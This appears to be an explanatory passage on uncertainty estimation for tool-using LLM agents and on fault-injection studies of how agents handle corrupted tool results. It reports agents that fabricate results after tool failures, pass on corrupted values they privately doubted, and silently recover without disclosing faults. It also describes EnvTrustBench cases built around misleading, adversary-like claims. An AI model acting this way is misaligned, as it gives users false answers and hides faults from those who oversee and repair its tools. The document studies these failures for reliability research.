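The entropy of a text answer depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model is asked ten times how many kettles are in stock, and it answers "12" four times, "twelve kettles" three times, "there are 12 left" twice and "none" once. Treated as four different answers, these have an entropy of 1.85 bits, even though nine of the ten give the same number.

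Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go in the same group. The ten answers form two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so their semantic entropy is 0.469 bits. In the Strong Tool Approximation, semantic entropy can replace the first term, which gives $H(C\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)$, where $C$ is the answer's group.

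The approximation leaves out the uncertainty of the call. Semantic entropy could also measure this, but a measure that needs less compute seems to do at least as well. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well different uncertainty scores separate correct calls from incorrect ones, using eight open-weight models and tasks from a public function-calling benchmark. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

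Across four kinds of task combined, semantic entropy from ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.72. A score based on the total probability of a single call, generated by always picking the likeliest next token, reached 0.76. Ye and colleagues grouped calls by exact text because the usual check for equivalent meaning works badly on code. Grouping them by program structure, so that the order of arguments doesn't matter, improved semantic entropy. These scores can help detect when the agent is about to look up the wrong kettle, but they don't measure whether the database has the right count.

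### Extending it to retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy treat the retrieved document as the tool result $z$. The search runs automatically, so there is no call to model, and the formula has only three terms:

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid x)-H(z\mid y,x)$$

Each candidate document has a probability based on its similarity to the question. If one of five documents has a probability of 0.92 and the others 0.02 each, the entropy is 0.56 bits. If all five are equally likely, the entropy is 2.32 bits, which may mean that none of them is relevant.

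It may also mean that all five documents are relevant. If they all give the same correct price for a kettle, the answer doesn't depend on which one is chosen, but the approximation still gives 2.32 bits of uncertainty, all of which the dropped third term would have removed. The opposite error occurs when a document about kettledrums matches the query far better than any other, because the retrieval entropy is then low even though the document is useless.

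### The experiments

To test the approximation, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy needed questions that a model could answer only with a tool. They generated 150 new data points from each of two standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of diabetes patients, so that the models could not have seen the points in training. GPT-4o turned each point into a short story. In one, Sarah wants one species of iris and Emma wants another, and the agent has to work out from a flower's measurements who will take it home.

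The tool was a noisy lookup table. It picked a class at random on half of the questions and gave the right class a high probability on the other half. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. The first 30 questions in each dataset were used to train the neural networks for the negative terms, which left 120 for evaluating each metric.

The retrieval experiment used 150 yes/no questions from BoolQ, a dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. The system took the five passages most similar to the question and randomly selected one, with probabilities based on their scores.

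The table gives the AUROC of three uncertainty scores: the approximation with semantic entropy, the semantic entropy of the answer alone, and the entropy of the tool or retriever alone.

| Data | Model | Approximation | Answer alone | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Llama 3 8B | 0.845 | 0.615 | 0.806 |
| Iris | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.642 | 0.692 |
| Iris | Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.667 | 0.753 |
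| Diabetes | Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.515 | 0.664 |
| Diabetes | Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.516 | 0.781 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.570 | 0.629 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.635 |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.667 |

The approximation has the highest score in every row. The answer alone is a poor guide on the iris and diabetes questions because a model that repeats a random verdict gives consistent answers, so its entropy is low when the answer is least reliable. The approximation also beat the full formula with fitted terms, which scored between 0.635 and 0.766 on these questions. Leaving out the terms that are hard to estimate therefore worked better than including poor estimates of them.

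Most of the benefit, however, comes from the tool's entropy. In seven of the nine rows, adding the answer's entropy improves on the tool alone by 0.04 or less, which could be chance with so few questions. The test also favours the tool's entropy, because the tool was random on half the questions and the score was computed from its exact probabilities. Even so, tool entropy cannot score perfectly, because random guesses are sometimes right. If the model always copied the tool and the tool was always right when it wasn't random, tool entropy would score about 0.875 on the iris questions and 0.833 on the diabetes ones.

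The results are weaker on BoolQ, where the models could answer some questions from memory and often had to reason from the passage to the answer. With Mistral 7B, the entropy of the answer's exact wording scored 0.711, better than the approximation. The way the system turns similarities into probabilities may also weaken the results. If one passage has a similarity of 0.8 and four others have 0.3, using these similarities directly as logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) gives an entropy of 2.29 bits, barely below the maximum of 2.32. Unless the system rescales the similarities, the retrieval term will hardly vary between questions.

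### Spread is not error

The approximation needs the tool's entropy, which most tools don't provide. The inventory system, for example, returns `{"units": 12}` without probabilities. The model's uncertainty can also be hard to measure. Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial model services don't expose output probabilities, and that repeated sampling is slow and expensive over a long task. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 model calls.

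But even a tool with a known entropy can mislead the agent, because entropy measures how spread out the results are, not how far they are from the truth. The inventory system that drops a digit and returns 12 on every call has an entropy of zero. If the model copies the figure each time, the approximation gives 0 bits, the lowest possible uncertainty, for an answer that is off by 200 kettles. A yes/no tool that is right 90% of the time on a question has the same entropy as one that is wrong 90% of the time.

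The experiments don't reveal this problem because their tool favoured the right class when it was confident. A well-calibrated classifier behaves in the same way, since its probabilities describe its uncertainty about the world. A database has no such probabilities, so the spread of its results shows only whether its replies are consistent.

A shop needs the entropy of the true stock count given the tool's result, but the framework uses the entropy of the result given the call. The two can be very different. Suppose a tool reports every item as in stock when only half of them are. The result is certain before the call, so its entropy is 0 bits, but after the call the agent still has a full bit of uncertainty about whether the item is there. To calculate the entropy the shop needs, the agent has to apply Bayes' rule, using a prior and a model of the tool's errors.

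### Adding up a whole trajectory

Changdae Oh and colleagues extend the accounting to tasks with many steps in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. At each step $i$, the agent takes an action $A_i$ and receives an observation $O_i$ from a tool or a user. The environment state $E_i$ includes the conversation so far and the contents of any database. Total uncertainty $U$ over $T$ steps is

$$U(\mathcal F_{\le T})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\right]$$

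where $\mathcal F_{\le T}$ is the trajectory and the first term covers the task and the user's opening request. Within the sum, the first term is uncertainty about the agent's own actions and the second is uncertainty about what comes back.

This is the uncertainty of everything that happens in the task, whereas Lymperopoulos and Sarathy wanted the uncertainty of the final answer. In the forecasting example, with the prompt fixed, the two steps together have 0.550 bits of entropy, the same value the Strong Tool Approximation gives. So when there is only one possible call, the approximation replaces the entropy of the answer with that of the whole sequence.

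Oh and colleagues tested how well existing measures of action uncertainty predict an agent's success or failure on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents, once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. The measures included the average negative log-probability of the agent's words and the confidence it stated at each turn.

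| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, negative log-probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Several of these scores are close to chance. The last row is also based on only about four failures, so it is weak evidence either way. Average uncertainty over each trajectory didn't separate failures from successes. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failing runs than of successful ones.

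Observation uncertainty is harder to measure, because the agent usually doesn't know the distribution that produced the observation. The agent could estimate it with the probabilities its own model assigns to incoming text. Oh and colleagues compared these with the probabilities from the model that wrote the customer's messages, and found large differences. A separate model, prompted to predict the next message as an impartial observer, often came closer.

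The comparison covers only the customer's messages. In the benchmark, the call and the database completely determine each tool result, so there is no uncertainty about the result once both are known. An agent that can't see the database is still uncertain about what the tool will return.

Adding positive terms also means total uncertainty can only grow, although a good stock check should reduce it. Oh and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the information gained whenever an action consults a user or tool and is consistent with the stored data. Otherwise, the step adds to the total as before. This would credit the agent for asking useful questions, but also for accepting a plausible wrong count. They acknowledge that their formulation may not suit unreliable observations, which may require explicitly modeling trust in tool outputs.

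### Five sources

Lin and colleagues classify uncertainty by where it comes from, partly because different sources call for different responses. The shop examples here illustrate their five categories.

| Source | Example in the shop | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | The owner asks for "more kettles" without saying which kind | Ask for clarification |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The model doesn't know a supplier's current terms | Look them up or defer to someone else |
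| Tools and environment | The inventory system returns an old count | Verify it, repeat the query or use another source |
| Accumulated error | A misread count distorts every later order | Replan, roll back or intervene early |
| Other agents | Two agents agree because both read the same bad record | Weigh the claims and keep dissenting views |

The categories overlap. A bad count begins as a tool problem, becomes an accumulated error once the agent has built a plan on it, and becomes a problem between agents when another agent reads the plan. Uncertainty from different steps also can't be combined simply by multiplying confidence figures. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that each succeed half of the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both depend on the same coin toss, the chance is 50%, and if the second succeeds only when the first fails, it is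 zero. Two lookups in one faulty database can be linked in the same way.

Matsnev tested a simpler division by prompting agents to report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the chosen action and their uncertainty about whether the user had fully specified the request. When that uncertainty passed a threshold, the agent asked for clarification. Half of the test tasks had details deliberately removed. On a set of household tasks, averaged over five models, this method improved the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% compared with a prompt that asked for a single confidence figure. (F1 combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of unclear tasks in which the agent asked one.) The gain suggests that separate figures are useful when each leads to a different action, although neither figure here measures a tool's reliability.

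### When the agent can call again

Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, for example with more training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and can't be reduced. Lin and colleagues' first two categories follow this division, but tool noise doesn't fit it well. When a tool returns a doubtful count, the noise is aleatoric because nothing in the model can remove it, but the agent may then reduce it by querying the tool again.

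Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the division is unstable even without agents. Suppose a learner has concluded that a supplier's feed is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses still possible, because only two of infinitely many error rates are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers and other models in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

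Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty by calling a tool again depends on how the tool's errors are related across calls. Suppose the agent thinks a kettle is equally likely to be in or out of stock, and the tool is right 90% of the time in either case. One report leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If the errors in a second call are independent of those in the first, the two reports will agree 82% of the time, leaving 0.095 bits, and disagree 18% of the time, leaving 1 bit. The average is 0.258 bits, a little over half the uncertainty left after one report. But if the second call reads the same cached record, the uncertainty stays at 0.469 bits, however many times the agent repeats the call.

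An agent that estimated the tool's entropy from the variation between repeated calls would rank the two sources in the wrong order. The cached record never varies, so the agent would estimate its entropy as zero. The independent calls are the better source, but they would sometimes disagree, so the agent would estimate a higher entropy for them.

A retry ten minutes later may return a different count because the shop has sold kettles since, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either count was wrong. A person could settle the question by counting the boxes, but that may cost more than a mistaken order. One school of thought that Kirchhof and colleagues review uses the two terms as labels for the uncertainty that a practitioner does or doesn't intend to reduce. That usage suits agents best, provided that the labels refer to a particular set of available calls and a budget for making them.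 Uncertainty about the same count can then be irreducible for an agent with only the cached database and reducible for one that can ask the warehouse for a recount.

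## Whether agents notice wrong results

A recount can correct a wrong stock figure, but an agent will ask for one only if it suspects an error. Researchers measure how often agents suspect errors through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a tool result and observe how the agent responds.

### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave five models each problem with a calculator's output. They then broke the calculator so that it replaced a digit (25 became 21), added or removed digits (25 became 205), or flipped the sign (25 became −25).

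The models could do this arithmetic fairly well on their own, but with the broken calculator their accuracy fell up to 47% below their best scores without a tool. They tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it. The only exception was flipped signs, which caused no drastic drop for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

Sun and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a disclaimer that the tool can be wrong and that the model should verify its output. The second added a confidence score for the output, and the third was a checklist covering the sign, magnitude and digits. The table gives the percentage of problems each model answered correctly with the broken calculator after writing out its reasoning.

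| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The confidence score and the checklist had an unfair advantage. The researchers calculated the score from the distance between the wrong output and the right answer, and they wrote the checklist knowing how they had corrupted the results. Even so, neither did clearly better than the plain disclaimer, so most of the benefit probably came from telling the model that the tool could be wrong.

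In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject an output, and half of the outputs were correct. Without a warning or written reasoning, they judged between 62% and 92% of the outputs correctly. The larger models could reject most wrong outputs even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Without a warning, the smaller models accepted too many wrong outputs, and when warned, they rejected many correct ones.

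Whether the models rejected a wrong result depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. For example, changing 123 to 119 alters two characters, while changing it to −123 adds only one, even though the numerical error is much larger. All the models became much worse at spotting errors once the right answer exceeded a million.

### Newer models and other tools

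Later models still copy wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of the tools was a code executor that multiplied or divided each printed number by a random factor and sometimes flipped its sign. The models solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool. When the factor changed a number by between 1% and 100%, they gave the wrong number as their final answer 35.5% of the time. When the change was larger, they still did so 24.5% of the time. They accepted the wrong number more often when the tool had not flipped its sign.

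Corrupted web search results misled the models more. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the results to contain a plausible false answer, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time overall and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Without a tool, for example, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search. The models even adopted unrelated values, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

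Some of this deference is reasonable. Adoption was highest for facts that change quickly, where a model should trust a search over its memory. Deference is harder to defend on arithmetic or on facts that don't change, such as the name of the first animal in orbit.

More capable models don't always adopt fewer wrong results. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally did, but not with every tool. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted about half of the plausible false answers in a smaller search test. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite trend for agents that consult a graph neural network, a trained model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. These agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and the stronger ones did so more completely.

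### Loud and quiet failures

In a task with many steps, an agent may notice a fault but fail to work around it, or finish correctly without noticing it. Kraishan (2026) measured these outcomes separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments that include a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. The environments run as ordinary programs, so a researcher can inspect their final state. A layer of software between the agent and its tools injected one of four types of fault per trial. Three were explicit, or "loud": a timeout, a tool reported as unavailable, and a call rejected as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the fourth, called "quiet", the call succeeded but the layer altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item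 from a list.

The six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it acts, and an ordinary model. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. A separate language model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials contained a fault, and its judgments matched Kraishan's own labels on 85.9% of 92 trials.

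| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of all trials with an explicit error. The three rates are almost equal, even though the faults require different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message much more than to the content of a result.

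Dividing the 58.8% in the last row by the 26.8% in the first gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 for an agent's doubt about a well-formed result. If 5% of a tool's results are corrupted, doubt from the agent raises the probability of corruption to about 10%, and the absence of doubt lowers it to about 3%. If a shop owner ordered a recount whenever the agent sounded doubtful, most of the recounts would be of figures that were already correct.

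No agent could have noticed every corrupted value. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is visibly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look normal. The 58.8% figure averages over both kinds of error, which may be why its 95% confidence interval is so wide (45.7% to 71.2%).

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents through 2,100 trials with faults, using real files, databases and a local web server. When a tool returned incomplete data or distorted figures, 38.3% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. In most of the other runs with denied access, the agent admitted that it had no answer. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents recover poorly from silent failures.

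### Reasoning models and noticing

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help an agent more with finding another course of action than with checking a value.

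The evidence for this is thin. It comes from only three pairs, and the Qwen pair had by far the largest gap in noticing, at 16.6 points. The DeepSeek reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The judge counted agents that had doubts but didn't express them as not having noticed.

Studies that look at the final answer, however, suggest that reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave false answers 8.3 percentage points more often when they could not reason step by step. Yang and colleagues found that when reasoning was switched on, two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible wrong results from each of the three tools. So a reasoning model may comment less on a bad result and still be less likely to use it.

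When Kraishan's trials are compared within the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high if the agent treated the result as a problem. With the model also held constant, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Across all faults, agents that noticed recovered 55.6% of the time and the others 55.7%, but this comparison is misleading because agents often missed corrupted values yet recovered from them fairly well.

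The recovery rates in the table should be compared with a baseline of 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly made things worse. The 60.4% rate for corrupted values covers only changes to the environment, so an agent that reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user can still count as having recovered.

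### When a warning helps

Kraishan also tested adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. With corrupted values, the agent noticed a problem in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it. Sun and colleagues, however, found that a warning of similar length raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. Yang and colleagues also found that instructions to verify results worked, so the difference between old and new models alone does not explain the disagreement.

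| | Sun and colleagues | Kraishan | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One arithmetic problem | A series of requests in a simulated environment | A factual question, a summary or a calculation |
| Models | Five models from 2024 or earlier | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning | A mix of models, most of them newer |
| Measure | Correct final answer | Agent's words treat the result as a problem | Wrong content in the final answer |
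| Effect of the warning | Large for most of the weaker models | None found | Fewer wrong results adopted with all three tools |

Kraishan's explanation is that the 2024 models were asked to judge a single output, whereas an agent has to notice an anomaly while following a plan. This may be part of the reason, but the large gains in 2024 came when the models were solving the problems rather than accepting or rejecting an output.

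Whether the model has something to compare the result with probably matters more. It can check a calculator's output by redoing the sum, and its training may have included the right answer to a search query. But it has no independent information about the balance in a simulated trading account, even if it is told to check.

The prompts also differed, in that Sun and colleagues explicitly told the models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan's line did not include this warning. Kraishan's standard prompt also already included an instruction for all the agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Scoring may also have hidden a benefit, since an agent that quietly replaced a wrong value would count as a success in Sun and colleagues' 2024 study but as a failure to notice in Kraishan's trials.

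Kraishan's null result is also imprecise. Each arm had fewer than a hundred trials with corrupted values, so an improvement of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Kraishan describes it as a result for one prompt on two models.

Other tests also suggest that warnings help only partly, as with the misleading clues in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that interpret images. When a tool falsely claimed that an object in the picture was absent, the agent's belief that it was there fell sharply, and a prompt to be sceptical only partly restored it. On ordinary calls, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

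### Correct answers that hide a fault

An agent can receive a wrong tool result and still answer correctly. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of belief revision presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that returned unaltered results.

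Across 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of corruption, 87.5% of the judged runs still ended with the correct answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent answered correctly without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. By subtraction, it both answered correctly and acknowledged the error in about 33%. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written. Recovery varied most by model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

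These rates are high partly because the agents had a chance to recover. Each agent had already answered the question correctly once, and every later tool call returned an unaltered result. A model may also have known some answers from training. By comparison, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) estimates that a corrupted parameter in a tool call leads to a wrong final answer about 62% of the time. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which removed evidence from tool results, at least one model could solve about half the cases when the loss was light or moderate, but only 2.1% when it was heavy.

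In the ICML runs, 54.8% of answers are right and 12.5% are wrong. The wrong answers, like the right ones, may carry no warning, in which case a user who reads only the final answers couldn't tell them apart. If none of the wrong answers carried a warning, 19% of the answers without one would be wrong. The user therefore can't tell from the absence of a warning whether the tools worked.

When an agent recovers from a wrong tool result without reporting it, the people who could fix the fault don't learn about it. Suppose a shop's agent reads a false price from one supplier's feed, later finds the right price elsewhere, and reports only the right one. The owner gets a correct answer, but the feed stays broken and the next agent to use it will trust it just as much. A reliability estimate based on final answers would count the false price as a success.

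Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned a corrupted result and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the corrupted one without a warning. The agents also often made more tool calls when results were corrupted, which suggests that they had detected something. Checking a log of the agent's reasoning and tool calls can therefore reveal a problem that does not show up in the final answer.

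### EnvTrustBench

*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark of cases in which an agent encounters a false claim that it could catch by checking a second file. In one case, the agent must choose the ledger for a billing job. The current registry and policy name one ledger, but a guidance note claims that the job still uses an archived one. Agents chose the archived ledger in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

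Sheng and colleagues define an evidence-grounding defect as a case in which an agent treats a claim it has observed as sufficient reason to act, doesn't check it against available current evidence, and does the wrong thing as a result. Two programs score each run. One checks the final files and side effects, and the other checks the trajectory to determine whether the false claim led to the wrong action. A run doesn't fail merely because the agent read the claim or didn't comment on it.

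A generator turned 11 scenarios, such as choosing a backup to restore or deciding whether to replace a password, into 55 cases. The researchers ran each case five times on each of 14 combinations of a model and an agent program. The agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Agents took the wrong path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). The table shows the percentage of runs that failed for each combination.

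| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 88.7 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 85.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.4 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.0 | – | – | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.6 | – | – | 96.4 | 94.2 |

The project's public leaderboard, EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* (2026), gives the same overall rate, but some of its individual rates differ by a few points. For example, it lists Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 90.9%.

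The averages hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best performer overall, never failed when deciding whether a database migration could go ahead, but failed every time when choosing a ledger or a login component. Qwen3.6-Plus chose the wrong login component in 8% of runs with Codex and 96% with Claude Code. These results don't support a single ranking of how sceptical the models are.

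Sheng and colleagues make clear that the 83.3% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Every case contains a misleading claim, and the generator used feedback from earlier runs to design later cases, which may have made them harder. Some of the claims come from a simulated adversary and recommend a particular action, so they are closer to an attack than a dropped digit is.

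In the successful migration runs, the agent found a downloaded script presented as authorisation for the migration. It read the script before running it, saw that the script would overwrite the decision file, and looked for a current record of approval. The agent programs did not require these checks. Sheng and colleagues inspected the source code of four of them and found that all four can block a command from running, but none can make the agent verify a claim before relying on it.

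### Checks on a single result

A program can check every result automatically, whether or not the agent is suspicious. The simplest checks concern format. A schema check confirms that a stock count is a whole number in the right field. A range check adds limits, such as 0 to 500 kettles, so it also catches −3 and 12 million. Both miss wrong values within the limits, such as 12 in place of 212. Kraishan's corrupted values nearly always kept the type and shape of the originals, so a schema check would have passed almost all of them.

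An incomplete list also passes a schema check, because each record in it is valid. If the service reports the total number of records, a program can compare that total with the number received. This check would catch the service that holds 10,000 records and returns 1,000, unless the reported total is wrong too.

A rough estimate can catch values that are possible but implausible. In Sun and colleagues' example, 120 × 131 should be above 10,000 and end in zero, so 1,572 is clearly wrong. Estimating before reading the result is safer, because a model that has already seen a wrong number may try to justify it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents in simulated physical environments predict the outcome of an action, compare the prediction with what they observe, and then update their beliefs. This method raised success rates on three benchmarks.

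An agent that checks a result against an estimate will miss errors smaller than the estimate's margin of error. If the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of two, the agent would accept most of Kraishan's corrupted numbers, which were off by 20% to 60%. Estimating also doesn't help when the agent has no idea what to expect, and it can lead the agent to flag an unusual but correct result.

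Comparison with earlier results gives a tighter estimate. If the warehouse held 216 kettles yesterday and has since sold four and received none, today's count should be 212, so a report of 12 is suspicious. This works well for a fault that has just begun, but it misses one that was there from the start. For example, if a tool always leaves out the second warehouse, each wrong count is consistent with the last. A tool stuck at 12 also gives consistent counts, and the fault shows only when the shop compares them with its sales and deliveries. The check can't help on the first call because there is no earlier result.

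After an action, the agent can check whether the world changed as intended. If `place_order` reports success, a separate query should show one new order for 50 kettles. This query catches accidental duplicates and orders the supplier never recorded. Such checks are particularly valuable because mistakes in steps that change something do the most harm. *SABER* found that each additional deviation in such steps cut an agent's odds of success by 55% to 96% in simulated airline and retail tasks, while deviations in steps that only gathered information had little effect.

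But checking the order doesn't show whether the shop needed the kettles. If the agent ordered them because of a false stock count, the order will appear exactly as placed. The check can also be wrong if it reads a cached copy from before the order or if the supplier takes an hour to record it.

Another approach is to check the agent's answer against everything the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that flags an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool result. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. They wrote these checks in code because an earlier version, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was made up, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of 118 rejections).

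The full monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It also used a stronger model to review the agent's steps after an error, so the code checks may account for only part of the improvement. The checks catch figures that the agent made up or added wrongly, but they can't catch a wrong figure that came from a tool. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, an agent received half of the rows in a file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, and adding up the same rows again would not reveal the error.

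## When agents reject or ignore correct results

An agent can also go wrong when its tools work. Suppose the warehouse holds 12 kettles, but the agent tells the owner that there are 40 and orders nothing. A test that scores only the final answer counts one error, whichever of these happened:

- The agent never called the inventory tool and guessed.
- The agent called the tool, received 12 and did not use it.
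- The call returned nothing, and the agent made up a result.
- The agent read the 12, judged it to be wrong and kept its own estimate.

Only an agent that reads the correct result and disbelieves it has judged whether the result is reliable. Telling agents to trust their tools might help in that case, but it wouldn't help an agent that forgot to call the tool.

Reading the trajectory is enough to tell most of these cases apart, but benchmarks often ignore it. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the usual scoring treats an invented result and an honest report of failure alike if neither gives the right answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, avoid this by setting the failed result in advance for each of 100 tasks, so they can check any later claim of success against known evidence. An agent's disbelief in a tool result is harder to detect, because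 the trajectory shows it only if the agent writes down its reasons.

### ToolFailBench

In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The agent needs a tool for 750 of the tasks, and a simulated tool returns a value that the model would be unlikely to guess, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining a concept, which the agent should answer directly even though the same tools are available.

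Each response gets one label. On tasks that need a tool, a failure is a Tool-Skip (no call ran), a Result-Ignore (the answer doesn't reflect what the tool returned) or an Output-Fabrication (the answer adds invented data to a real result). On control tasks, any call counts as Unnecessary-Tool-Use. A rule-based program and two language models label every response, and the majority decides. The table gives percentages for eight of the models.

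| Model | Used the result correctly | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary call on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
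| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
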